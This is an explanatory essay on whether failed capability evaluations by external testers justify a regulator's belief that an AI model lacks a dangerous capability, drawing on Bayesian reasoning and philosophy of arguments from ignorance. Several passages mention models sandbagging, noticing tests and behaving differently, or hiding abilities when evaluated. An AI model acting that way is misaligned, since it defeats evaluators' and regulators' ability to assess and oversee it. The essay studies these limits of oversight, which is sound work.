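# Whether external AI evaluations can justify a regulator's belief that a model lacks a capability

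## What a negative evaluation result says and who relies on it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and so do outside bodies. Governments increasingly rely on those outside bodies to learn how dangerous a model is.

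If testers get a model to write code that breaks into a computer, they have shown that it can write such code. Often, though, the model fails, and a regulator has to decide how to interpret the failure. A capable model can fail for many reasons, such as a poor prompt, a refusal, or the lack of a tool that a real attacker would have given it. So it is an open question when failing to find a capability justifies a regulator's belief that the model lacks it.

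### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators first work out how the model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, this triggers an action such as holding back the release.

One concern behind the biology tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is that a model could help people without scientific training carry out dangerous laboratory procedures. Testers ask the model for a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, and grade it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The institute also checked a selection of protocols in a real laboratory, because a protocol might read well and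 still fail in practice.

Before scoring a model, testers use prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort to draw out what it can do, a process called elicitation. They then repeat each task because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model and reports the average success rate. It first saw models write feasible instructions on these protocol tasks in late 2024. Its earlier attempts had produced null results, meaning that the capability did not show in those tests.

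*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator must specify before a result means anything: the version of the system, any fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), the route of access, the settings, the tools, and the budget of queries or text. Even with these specified, a null result shows only, roughly, that this version, with these tools and this much effort, did not succeed at these tasks in this many attempts. Concluding that the model is "safe to deploy" requires an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart spell out, which is that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability if evaluators cannot make it do well on the proxy tasks. Whether that holds depends on the choice of tasks and the quality of the elicitation, and the score contains no information about either.

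### What it means for a model to lack a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may get it wrong in a badly lit room but still has the ability. They think most machine-learning practitioners use a definition under which a model can do something if it does so reliably in at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings, surrounding software).

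Under that definition, a model has a capability if any set of conditions brings it out, so showing that the model lacks it means ruling out every set of conditions, and testers only ever try some of them. A regulator can narrow the range by leaving out conditions that no real user or attacker would create. The sense of "capability" that matters for regulation is therefore what a model can do under at least one realistic way of using it, whether or not it does so by default.

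Harding and Sharadin find the practitioners' definition incomplete, because a model may succeed by coincidence, for instance by having memorised the answers to a test. They propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Coincidental success matters less to a regulator worried about harm, since a memorised recipe for a toxin works as well as one the model worked out. But the condition about trying matters directly for null results, because a model that refused the task or held back has failed without showing that it is unable to do it.

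The word "reliably" doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Harding and Sharadin remark in a footnote that this depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

The gap between "can sometimes" and "does reliably" turns out to be large even on easy material. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. If *c* of the six answers were right, two scores follow:

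$$\text{pass@4} = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}4} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Pass@4 is the probability that at least one of four answers, drawn at random from the model's six, is correct, and it measures the ceiling of the model's ability. Pass^4 is the probability that all four are correct, and it measures the floor. The same answers can look like mastery or failure depending on which metric is used. A model that gets three of its six answers right scores 100% on pass@4 and 0% on pass^4.

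Kelly and colleagues extended both scores to whole families. The ceiling requires at least one success in sixteen attempts, and the floor requires success in all sixteen. The five best models reached 100% on the ceiling and averaged 85.8% on the floor. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 98.8% on the ceiling and 18.6% on the floor.

A company that wants to give a model routine work should care about the model's worst performance, but a claim that a model lacks a capability concerns its best performance, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being completely absent, partially present, and robustly present. Erratic performance is evidence only against robust presence, whereas a regulator who writes that a model "lacks"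 a capability normally means that it is completely absent.

The same experiment shows why a single failed question is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the cases where a model failed any question in a family of four, it failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together had only 11. A tester who had written only that variant would have concluded that most leading models could not do this kind of puzzle. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives the general rule that only consistent failure across similar items points to a real weakness.

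These percentages should not be applied to tests for dangerous abilities, because Kelly and colleagues picked tasks that models can mostly do and kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. On a long hacking exercise at the edge of a model's skill, a model that fails one task may well fail related ones. But retries still raise the chance of at least one success, and a low average score is compatible with an occasional success.

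### Who tests and who decides

An external evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests a model. A regulator here means any public body that acts on the evaluator's findings. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Carro and colleagues describe the EU as the first government to mandate evaluations of such models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems since it began testing in November 2023. Its purpose is to inform governments, and it cannot block a release itself.

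The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied those models with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers find capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

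Nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work alongside the government bodies. METR is known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would take to do the task.

An evaluator outside the company is not necessarily independent of it. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the British and American governments also test models. But government testers depend on developers for access too, and the British institute says it often cannot fine-tune the models it examines.

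### Three ways to have no evidence

A regulator may have no evidence that a model is dangerous because a test found none, because the evaluator reported nothing, or because no one ran a test. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside the evaluation.

The British institute published a good example of a null result, explaining what it examined, how it did so and what it could have missed. It investigated whether models sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform in tests, without being told to. It used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of past test runs and found no case of a model reasoning openly about an intention to do badly. In a few cases, models noticed the evaluation and behaved differently. The institute added that models might be sandbagging in ways that its monitor could not detect. This null result concerns a tendency rather than a capability,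 since the institute had already found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted.

When the American centre publishes nothing about a new model, people outside government cannot tell whether it tested the model and found nothing, found something and kept it confidential, or never tested it. In August 2026 members of the US Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre is not entirely silent, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. But outsiders also could not look up what testing to expect, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August and had not released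 it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

Some tests are never run because no one thought of the threat, or because evaluators lacked access, time or money. A published evaluation can have many such gaps. The British institute acknowledges that it does not push computing effort to the maximum and does not always build special software to help a model act as an agent. There may therefore be no result for a model with those advantages, even where published results cover the same model without them.

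Of these situations, only the null result comes from a known attempt to find the capability. Silence can also be informative if the evaluator would have reported finding something. That depends on the evaluator's habits and freedom to publish, which anyone relying on its silence has to establish separately.

### Two inferences, one on top of the other

A regulator's belief that a model lacks a capability usually rests on two inferences by different people. The evaluator infers from failed trials that the model cannot do the task, and the regulator infers from the evaluator's report, or from the absence of one, that the model lacks the capability.

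A test and the reporting of its results can fail separately. An evaluator may run a weak test and report it fully and promptly, giving the regulator an accurate account of a bad inference. Or an excellent test may find something alarming that a confidentiality agreement keeps from the regulator, who then mistakes the silence for good news. These failures need different remedies, such as better elicitation or a better proxy task for the weak test and a right to publish for the withheld result.

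Qualifications also get lost between the two. The executive summary of the British institute's report says there is not yet evidence of models attempting to sandbag spontaneously. The caution about what the monitor could not detect comes much later, in the body, and the admission that the institute may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities is in the introduction and the appendix. An official who reads only the summary could easily believe more than the testers claimed.

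Specialists disagree about what even the evaluator can infer from a negative result. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because no method shows that the testers drew out all of them. Others hold that testing can also give an upper bound under stated conditions. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for one case, misuse by people whom the testers can outperform at finding dangerous uses.

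## When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

A regulator who decides that a model lacks a capability because testers could not find it is making what philosophers call an argument from ignorance. This argument concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. People reason this way sensibly every day, although logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. The conditions that make the reasoning sensible also determine how strongly a null result supports the regulator's conclusion.

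### Why textbooks call it a fallacy

The usual example of an argument from ignorance is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The reverse argument is that ghosts don't exist because nobody has proved that they do. Neither conclusion follows by deduction, because a lack of proof is compatible with both. Some logicians think that nothing follows at all. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, quotes one of them, Robinson, who held that ignorance justifies suspending judgement but never taking a side. A regulator who agreed with Robinson would learn nothing about whether a model has a capability from a test that failed to find it.

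In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Adler (1998) attributes much of the appeal of arguing from ignorance to the ambiguity of the word "possible". The arguer moves from "nobody has proved this false" to "this is possible", and then to "it is reasonable to believe this". Applied to AI, the argument would be that nobody has shown that a model can help build a weapon, so possibly it can't, so it is reasonable to believe that it can't. The middle step holds for almost any model, including one that nobody has tested, so it can't support the last step. Adler distinguishes this fallacy from arguments that rest on an absence of evidence.

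Cummings gives two examples of the argument working well. In the first, a timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train lists stops at Dundalk and Drogheda, and a passenger infers that the train does not stop at Newry. In the second, a company tests a drug on 10,000 people in five countries, and a panel of experts finds no evidence of harm and concludes that the drug is harmless. The passenger's inference is stronger than the panel's, since a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 would probably not appear among 10,000. But in both cases someone looked where the evidence was likely to be.

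In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton defends as common and legitimate the argument that a claim is not true because we do not know it to be true. He says the argument has a premise that people usually leave unstated, which is that we would know if the claim were true. The quality of the argument depends on whether that premise is true. For a capability evaluation, the premise is that the testers would have found the capability if the model had it.

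### How far a null result lowers the probability

Even a good test can miss something, so evaluators can rarely assert that premise outright. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works with a weaker condition about probabilities. Write $C$ for "the model has the capability" and $N$ for a null result. Someone who is uncertain about $C$ should become less confident of it after a null result exactly when

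$$P(N \mid \text{not } C) > P(N \mid C)$$

In words, a null result has to be more likely if the capability is absent than if it is present. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

$$P(C \mid N) = P(C) \times \frac{P(N \mid C)}{P(N)}$$

The probability of a null result, $P(N)$, is a weighted average of its probability when the model has the capability, $P(N \mid C)$, and its probability when the model lacks it. If a null result is less likely when the model has the capability, then $P(N \mid C)$ is less than $P(N)$. The fraction $P(N \mid C)/P(N)$ is then less than one, so a null result lowers the probability of $C$.

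Stephens illustrates the condition with bear tracks. Someone who looks out of a cabin and sees no tracks in the snow has some evidence that no bear came by. Someone who never looks learns nothing, because they would see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Someone who looks also learns nothing if they know that a friend covers up every track. Similarly, if a model hid its abilities whenever it noticed a test, evaluators' failure to find a capability would be almost no evidence that the model lacked it.

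How much the probability falls depends on the quality of the test and on what the regulator believed beforehand. Let $p$ be the prior, meaning the probability before the test that the model has the capability. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the evaluation finds the capability if the model has it, and $f$ the rate of false alarms. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the formula for the probability of absence after a negative test. Rearranged to give the probability that the capability is still there, it becomes

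$$P(C \mid N) = \frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous task, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be expected to have the capability and 700 to lack it. A test with a 90% detection rate catches 270 of the 300 and misses 30. That leaves 730 null results, 30 of them from dangerous models, so the probability that a model has the capability after a null result is 30/730, or about 4%. With a detection rate of 30%, the test misses 210 dangerous models, and the probability is 210/910, or about 23%. Both evaluators could honestly report "nothing found", but the first result is much stronger evidence that the capability is absent.

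The probability that the model has the capability after a null result depends as much on the prior as on the test. The table gives this probability, again assuming no false alarms.

| Probability before the test | After a null result, 30% detection rate | After a null result, 90% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 23% | 4% |
| 80% | 74% | 29% |

When a weak test fails to find a capability that the regulator already thought unlikely, the remaining probability that the model has it is about the same (3.6%) as when a strong test fails to find a capability that the regulator thought 30% likely. In the first case, nearly all the reassurance comes from the regulator's prior belief. A regulator who forgets this may give the test too much credit.

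Officials can agree on how strongly a null result counts against a capability even if their priors differ. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Elliott Sober assessed failures to find evidence by comparing the probability of finding nothing under each hypothesis, which requires no prior. In the running example, a null result from the better test is ten times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. The ratio for the worse test is only about 1.4. An evaluator could report this ratio and leave the prior to the regulator. A regulator who starts with a 30% probability that the model has the capability and wants to end below 1% would need a test with a detection rate of nearly 98%.

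Untrained people seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a dialogue should be by an argument. Arguments for a positive claim averaged 4.53, and arguments for the corresponding negative claim averaged 4.27. Source reliability made a much bigger difference. Arguments from a better source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from a worse one, such as passers-by interviewed on television, averaged 3.21. The participants were judging topics like rail privatisation, so the experiment doesn't show that officials can estimate a detection rate. It does suggest that people consider the quality of evidence when its source is described to them, but a report of only "nothing found" omits that description.

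### Where the philosophers disagree

Walton's premise that we would know if the claim were true amounts to assuming a detection rate of 100%. Two conditions support this premise: the body of information is complete, or complete enough for the purpose (computer scientists call this the closed world assumption), and someone has searched it thoroughly. The train timetable meets both conditions. Aristotle's surviving works do not meet the first, as Walton points out, because some of his writings are lost. The absence of a topic from the surviving works therefore does not show that he never discussed it.

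For an AI evaluation, the first condition concerns test coverage, meaning how fully the tests cover the ways a capability could appear. Suppose the tests have a 60% chance of including a setting in which the capability would appear, and the testers have a 50% chance of finding it if such a setting is included. The detection rate is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Searching harder in the same settings can raise the rate to 60% at most. In the running example, finding nothing at that rate would still leave a probability of about 15% that the model has the capability.

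Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, keeps the outline of Walton's scheme but objects to several of its details. Someone who reads a complete list of football World Cup winners and concludes that Poland has never won is not ignorant of anything relevant, so Hinton regards this as ordinary deduction. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, count such cases as arguments from ignorance because they have the same form, but add that real situations seldom justify treating information as complete. Hinton disagrees and gives a class attendance list as an everyday counterexample. The dispute has little bearing on AI, since nobody has a complete list of the ways to use a model.

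Hinton's complaint about the word "known" matters more here, because Walton's scheme leaves open who would know. Hinton instead asks whether the people drawing the conclusion have access to reliable evidence, and whether they could reasonably expect to have it if the claim were true. An evaluator and a regulator can answer the second question differently, for instance when a confidentiality agreement binds the evaluator.

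Walton also counts precaution as a form of the argument. For example, if you don't know that a gun is unloaded, you assume that it is loaded. Hinton replies that a sensible person infers only that the gun might be loaded, and acts accordingly. Some theorists object to confining the argument to questions of belief. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents cases that its proponents regard as sound even where we need not expect to know the truth. But Hinton's distinction between belief and action is still useful to regulators. A regulator who restricts an untested model has adopted a cautious policy without learning anything about what the model can do. Nor does a regulator have to believe that a model lacks the capability to let it go on sale.

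Oaksford and Hahn differ from Walton and Hinton mainly in treating the strength of the argument as a quantity. They regard the textbook examples as weak arguments of an acceptable kind. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the approach to other supposed fallacies, whose strength also depends on their content. Completeness also comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone organising an office picnic who reports that Smith hasn't said that he isn't coming. This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it shows that he is coming if everybody has. In between, confidence should grow with the number of replies.

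Hinton thinks that the kind of gap in the evidence matters as well as its size. We may know that relevant information is missing, we may not know whether any is missing, or there may be no limit to what would be relevant. Drug safety is an example of the third kind, because a complete test would have to include every future patient. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of testing and accept a drug as safe enough. Capability tests are open-ended in the same way, and they often have known gaps as well, such as the British institute's limits on computing effort. Hinton considers the argument that something is absent because it wasn't found very weak when relevant information is known to be missing.

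These gaps do not rule out a justified belief, provided the regulator is ready to give it up. According to *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic*, investigators may accept a proposition as knowledge once they have proved it to the standard that suits the inquiry, but must withdraw it if later evidence defeats it.

Some philosophers instead explain the bad cases as illegitimate attempts to shift the burden of proof. On this view, a person who asserts that ghosts exist should give a reason rather than demand a disproof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the mistake without explaining it, because a failed search is sometimes a good reason. They think the ghost argument is weak because we doubt that any test could detect ghosts and already thought ghosts unlikely.

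### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often dismiss null results by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the wording of this slogan to a geological dispute of 1895. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates, not glaciers, brought certain foreign rocks to England, as anchors for their ships. He asked where the ridge of debris was that a great glacier should have left at its edge. Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell contradicted it when he argued against a theory that the sea had once covered the land, on the grounds that the sea would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had been found.

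Bell was consistent if the slogan means only that a weak search proves little, and Sober defends it to that extent. Strictly speaking, the slogan is false whenever a search is more likely to find evidence if the thing is present than if it is absent. But the effect can be so small that little harm comes from calling it no evidence. In the running example, finding nothing with a test that has a 1% detection rate would lower the probability only from 30% to 29.8%. The slogan is strictly true when nobody has looked, or when the test is equally likely to find nothing whether the thing is present or absent.

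Stephens suspects that some of the slogan's popularity comes from statistics. A trial that finds no significant difference between a drug and a placebo does not by itself show that the drug has no effect, since a badly designed trial can easily miss a real one. That is a good reason to ask for a test's detection rate, but not to ignore a null result when that rate is high.

The search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq shows how the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can become less convincing. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in June 2002 to argue that a lack of evidence for the weapons did not count against their existence. After the invasion, 1,200 inspectors searched for 15 months and found little. In 2004 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready for use. In Hinton's reconstruction, Blair's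 conclusion depends on an unstated premise that such a large search would have found any stockpiles.

Brewer thinks an absence of evidence can deserve attention even when nobody had much reason to expect any. Some geologists date the start of plate tectonics, the movement of slabs of the Earth's crust, partly by the absence of certain rocks from earlier periods. Although rocks that old may not have survived, Brewer defends the inference because it leads geologists to find out whether the rocks would have formed and lasted. That justifies further research, but it does not make the conclusion more probable. A regulator deciding about a release needs to know how probable it is that the model lacks the capability.

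The geologist Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, argues that evidence of plate tectonics has survived from periods before and after a long gap, so any evidence from the gap would probably have survived too. An AI evaluator can argue similarly that a test which finds a capability in comparable models would probably have found it in this one if it were there. The evaluator's argument fails if the new model differs from the others in a way that makes the test miss the capability, just as Stern's fails if some catastrophe destroyed only the rocks from the gap.

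## What a source must do before its silence can be relied on

Evaluators who find no dangerous capability know how hard they looked for one. A regulator usually knows less, because someone else ran the evaluation. The regulator has a report that mentions no dangerous capability, or no report at all, and expects that it would have heard any bad news by now. Philosophers have studied this kind of expectation mainly in newspaper readers, asking what must be true of a newspaper and its reader before the reader can learn anything from what the newspaper hasn't printed.

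### "I would have heard about it by now"

In his 2010 book *Relying on Others*, Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, explained when a source's silence can be relied on. He returned to the subject in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Others had noticed that inferring something from silence can be sound, but *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) credits Goldberg with the first systematic account of when it is.

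*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates the account with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague saying that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have read about it in the *New York Times* or another big newspaper. Goldberg treats this as an inference from two premises, as Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, explains. One is that Victoria remembers no such report. The other is that she would have come across one if Canada had declared war. She can check the first premise by searching her memory, but the second depends on the world around her. Goldberg gives five conditions under which a belief formed this way is reliable:

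1. A source exists. Some group in Victoria's community tends to report on matters like declarations of war.
2. The source covers the matter reliably, which means that it both uncovers truths of this kind and publicises them.
3. Enough time has passed. If Victoria expects to hear of a war within an hour, the newspaper must be able to find out and publish within an hour.
4. The source has been silent. Victoria has in fact come across no report of a war.
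5. Victoria would have received a report if the source had made one. Her internet connection has to work, for example.

Goldberg holds that a true belief that meets all five conditions is reliable enough to count as knowledge, leaving aside cases where the believer is right by luck.

The same paper describes a case where the reasoning goes wrong. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. Jim reasons exactly as Victoria does, but the claim is true, and racial injustice has made the newspaper's coverage of such matters unreliable. He might be right to reason this way about sport, since a newspaper can cover one subject well and another badly. Similarly, an evaluator's record on one kind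 of test is a limited guide to its reliability on another, since a team that reliably finds hacking abilities may have nobody who can judge a laboratory protocol.

Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects Goldberg's account with Walton's work on arguments from ignorance. Walton thinks the norms of a dialogue determine when people may treat an argument as closed. Hundleby regards Goldberg's cases as an extreme example, because the believer dismisses a surprising claim after hardly any exchange. This saves time if the source is good. But suppose an outside researcher tells an official that a model can do something dangerous, and the official replies that the evaluators would have mentioned it. That reply ends a conversation that might have exposed a gap in the evaluators' work.

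### Tracking, availability and timeliness

Pedersen and Kallestrup merge Goldberg's first three conditions into one, which they call the Epistemic Coverage Condition. A source meets it by tracking whether something is the case, making the relevant evidence available, and doing so in time. Unlike Goldberg's second condition, this version separates finding something out from passing it on. Silence and receptivity remain separate requirements.

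Pedersen and Kallestrup also use broader wording than Goldberg, who wrote of sources that investigate, report and communicate. Those verbs suit journalists but not eyesight, which people also rely on. The broader wording suits AI evaluation, where the regulator relies on evaluators, and evaluators rely on their tests in roughly the way that Victoria relies on her eyes to read the newspaper.

Another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, proposed that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picked it up, a requirement he called "epistemic penetration". Pedersen and Kallestrup give the example of national news agencies that depend on a global agency, which in turn depends on its reporters in the field. They agree with Gelfert that evidence must spread in this way, but they think their own condition already implies it.

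Findings about AI models can pass through a similar chain. A biologist working for the evaluator may notice something, which then has to reach the evaluator's managers, a contact at the regulator and finally the official who decides. Each step can lose some of the evidence. Suppose that a test has a 90% chance of finding a capability if the model has it. Suppose also that a finding has an 80% chance of leaving the evaluator, a 90% chance of then arriving before the decision, and a 95% chance of then reaching an official who reads it. The probability that the regulator would have heard about the capability is

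$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.62$$

Suppose an official starts with a 30% probability that the model has the capability. By Bayes' rule, an official who then hears nothing should still put the probability at about 14%, while an evaluator who saw the test find nothing should put it at about 4%. The official could close most of this gap by asking the evaluator whether the test took place and what it found. An honest and complete report of a null result would remove the doubt about whether a finding went unreported, but not the doubt about whether the test would have detected the capability.

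Applied to an evaluator and a regulator, the conditions come to this:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Existence | Some external body tests models for this capability and tends to report what it finds. |
| Tracking | The tests reach the ways in which the capability could appear, and the testers draw it out and recognise it. |
| Availability | Whatever the evaluator finds gets to the regulator unfiltered. |
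| Timeliness | Findings arrive before the regulator decides and still describe the model that people are using. |
| Silence | The regulator has received no evidence from the evaluator that the model has the capability. |
| Receptivity | If such evidence arrived, an official able to act on it would read and understand it. |

The regulator can check the last two largely from its own files and procedures. To check the others, it needs information about the evaluator, the tests and the developer.

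### How no evidence for something becomes evidence against it

Philosophers who study truth often start from the equivalence schema, which is that it is true that *p* if and only if *p*. Pedersen and Kallestrup propose a counterpart for evidence. When a source provides good coverage, "for a high proportion of values of *p*", a person who relies on it has evidence that *p* if and only if *p*.

Let $p$ be the claim that a model has some capability. Write $E(p)$ for "the regulator, by relying on the evaluator, has evidence good enough to justify believing $p$". For the claims to which it applies, the schema is

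$$E(p) \leftrightarrow p$$

Assume that the schema holds both for $p$ and for its negation, $\neg p$, the claim that the model lacks the capability. Now suppose that the regulator has no such evidence for the capability. The argument takes two steps:

$$\neg E(p) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg p \;\Rightarrow\; E(\neg p)$$

The first step follows because, under the schema, the regulator would have had evidence of the capability if the model had it. The second step applies the schema to the negative claim, so if the model lacks the capability, the regulator has evidence of that lack. Therefore, whenever the regulator lacks evidence good enough to justify believing that the model has the capability, it has evidence good enough to justify believing that the model doesn't. Pedersen and Kallestrup call this striking, since it is close to what people deny when they say that absence of evidence is not evidence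 of absence.

The logic is valid, so any objection has to be to the schema. No real source satisfies it without exception. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive, which briefly gave its readers evidence for something false. In some subjects, satisfying the schema may be impossible. Pedersen and Kallestrup suspect that arithmetic is one, because the incompleteness theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.

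The schema holds only "for a high proportion of values of *p*", so it guarantees that the source is right about most matters, while the regulator wants to know about one capability. If an evaluator has good coverage of 95 out of 100 capabilities, the regulator can be fairly confident about a typical one. But if the five exceptions are the newest and most dangerous capabilities, which are also the hardest to test for, the 95% figure is no reason for confidence about any of them.

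An evaluator can also achieve a high proportion without ever reporting anything about any model. Suppose that a model has only five of the 100 capabilities. The schema holds for the 95 it lacks, because the regulator has no evidence that the model has them. It fails only for the five that the model has, which are the only ones that matter. The silent evaluator does badly on the negative claims, because it also provides no evidence that the 95 are missing. But a regulator who already counts silence as evidence of absence would credit the evaluator with being right on 95 of those claims too.

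A regulator should therefore ask about a narrower proportion, the share of models' actual capabilities that the evaluator would have found and reported to the regulator in time. This is the detection rate, extended to cover every step from the test to the official. An evaluator's past record can't establish this proportion if the models it tested had almost no dangerous capabilities to find. Pedersen and Kallestrup allow for a stricter standard, under which a reliable source must also get things right in situations that could easily have arisen. The silent evaluator fails that standard because it would have stayed silent about a model with all 100 capabilities.

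### Whether the regulator has to know that the coverage is good

The conditions so far concern the source's actual coverage. Philosophers disagree about whether good coverage is enough, or whether the person relying on it must also have reasons to think it is good. Reliabilists judge a belief by whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Internalists require the believer to have access to something that supports the belief.

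Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* describes an internalist argument that Laurence BonJour made in the 1980s. BonJour imagined someone who forms beliefs by a perfectly reliable process but has no idea that it is reliable, and concluded that reliability isn't enough to make the beliefs rational. Fricker adds that philosophers now widely accept reliability as a necessary condition for knowledge. Internalists and reliabilists can therefore agree that a regulator with bad coverage doesn't know that a capability is absent, however good its reasons looked.

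Philosophers still disagree about whether a source's undetected unreliability makes a hearer's belief less justified. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, discusses a case from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and announces the result. In a second version, the test only appears thorough and the doctor is guessing, but the patient notices no difference. Schmitt's intuition is that the patient's belief is equally justified in both versions. Goldberg disagrees because he thinks justification must stay linked to truth. Gerken defends a more traditional kind of reliabilism, on which an informant's unreliability, if the hearer can't detect it, may deprive the hearer of knowledge without making the belief less justified.

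If an evaluator takes the doctor's place, the disagreement is about blame and risk. A regulator who trusted a sloppy evaluation that looked thorough may have done nothing wrong. But that doesn't make the public safer, because the chance that the model is dangerous depends on the testing actually done. For a decision about release, the quality of the coverage matters more than whether the regulator deserves criticism for trusting the evaluation.

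Goldberg doesn't think good coverage is always enough. On his account, knowledge requires the five conditions, while a *justified* belief requires the believer to be sensitive to the social conditions that make good coverage likely. Victoria expects prompt news of a war because she has a roughly accurate sense of how newspapers work. If the newspapers happened to be unable to report foreign news for an hour, her belief during that hour could still be justified, but it would not be knowledge.

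Palermos objects that this puts the burden back on the individual. Goldberg argues that justification depends partly on a person's community. He compares two people who are alike on the inside but live in communities with different coverage, and says their beliefs differ in reliability. Palermos replies that if both people are reliable, they can't be alike on the inside, because each must have adjusted their expectations to the coverage they get. Palermos would instead share the credit for a true belief between the believer and the community.

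The objection points to a task regulators can't delegate to the evaluator, which is to revise what they infer from its silence when its reporting habits change. The American centre, for example, decided to stop publishing some of its reports. An official who relied on those reports and drew the same conclusions from silence before and after the change would lack the sensitivity that Goldberg requires.

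### Can an official rely on experts without checking their answers?

A dispute about scientific expertise raises the same problem. Ava Thomas Wright, building on John Stuart Mill, argued in 2021 that laypeople can trust scientists only if they are assured that the scientists can answer every objection that might undermine their claims. Because laypeople can't tell serious objections from silly ones, Wright concluded that even silly objections shouldn't be censored. In 2025 Hrishikesh Joshi went further and argued that experts must actually answer objections in public, including bad ones. He applied the argument to experts who rely on other experts too, since a specialist in one area of climatology is a layperson in most others.

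On Joshi's view, an online post complaining that evaluators gave a model too little time would weaken a regulator's grounds for trusting the result until the evaluators replied. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, thinks requiring a reply is self-defeating, because someone who can't judge the objection can't judge the reply either. If trust depended on seeing experts win the argument, laypeople could never have it, however often experts replied.

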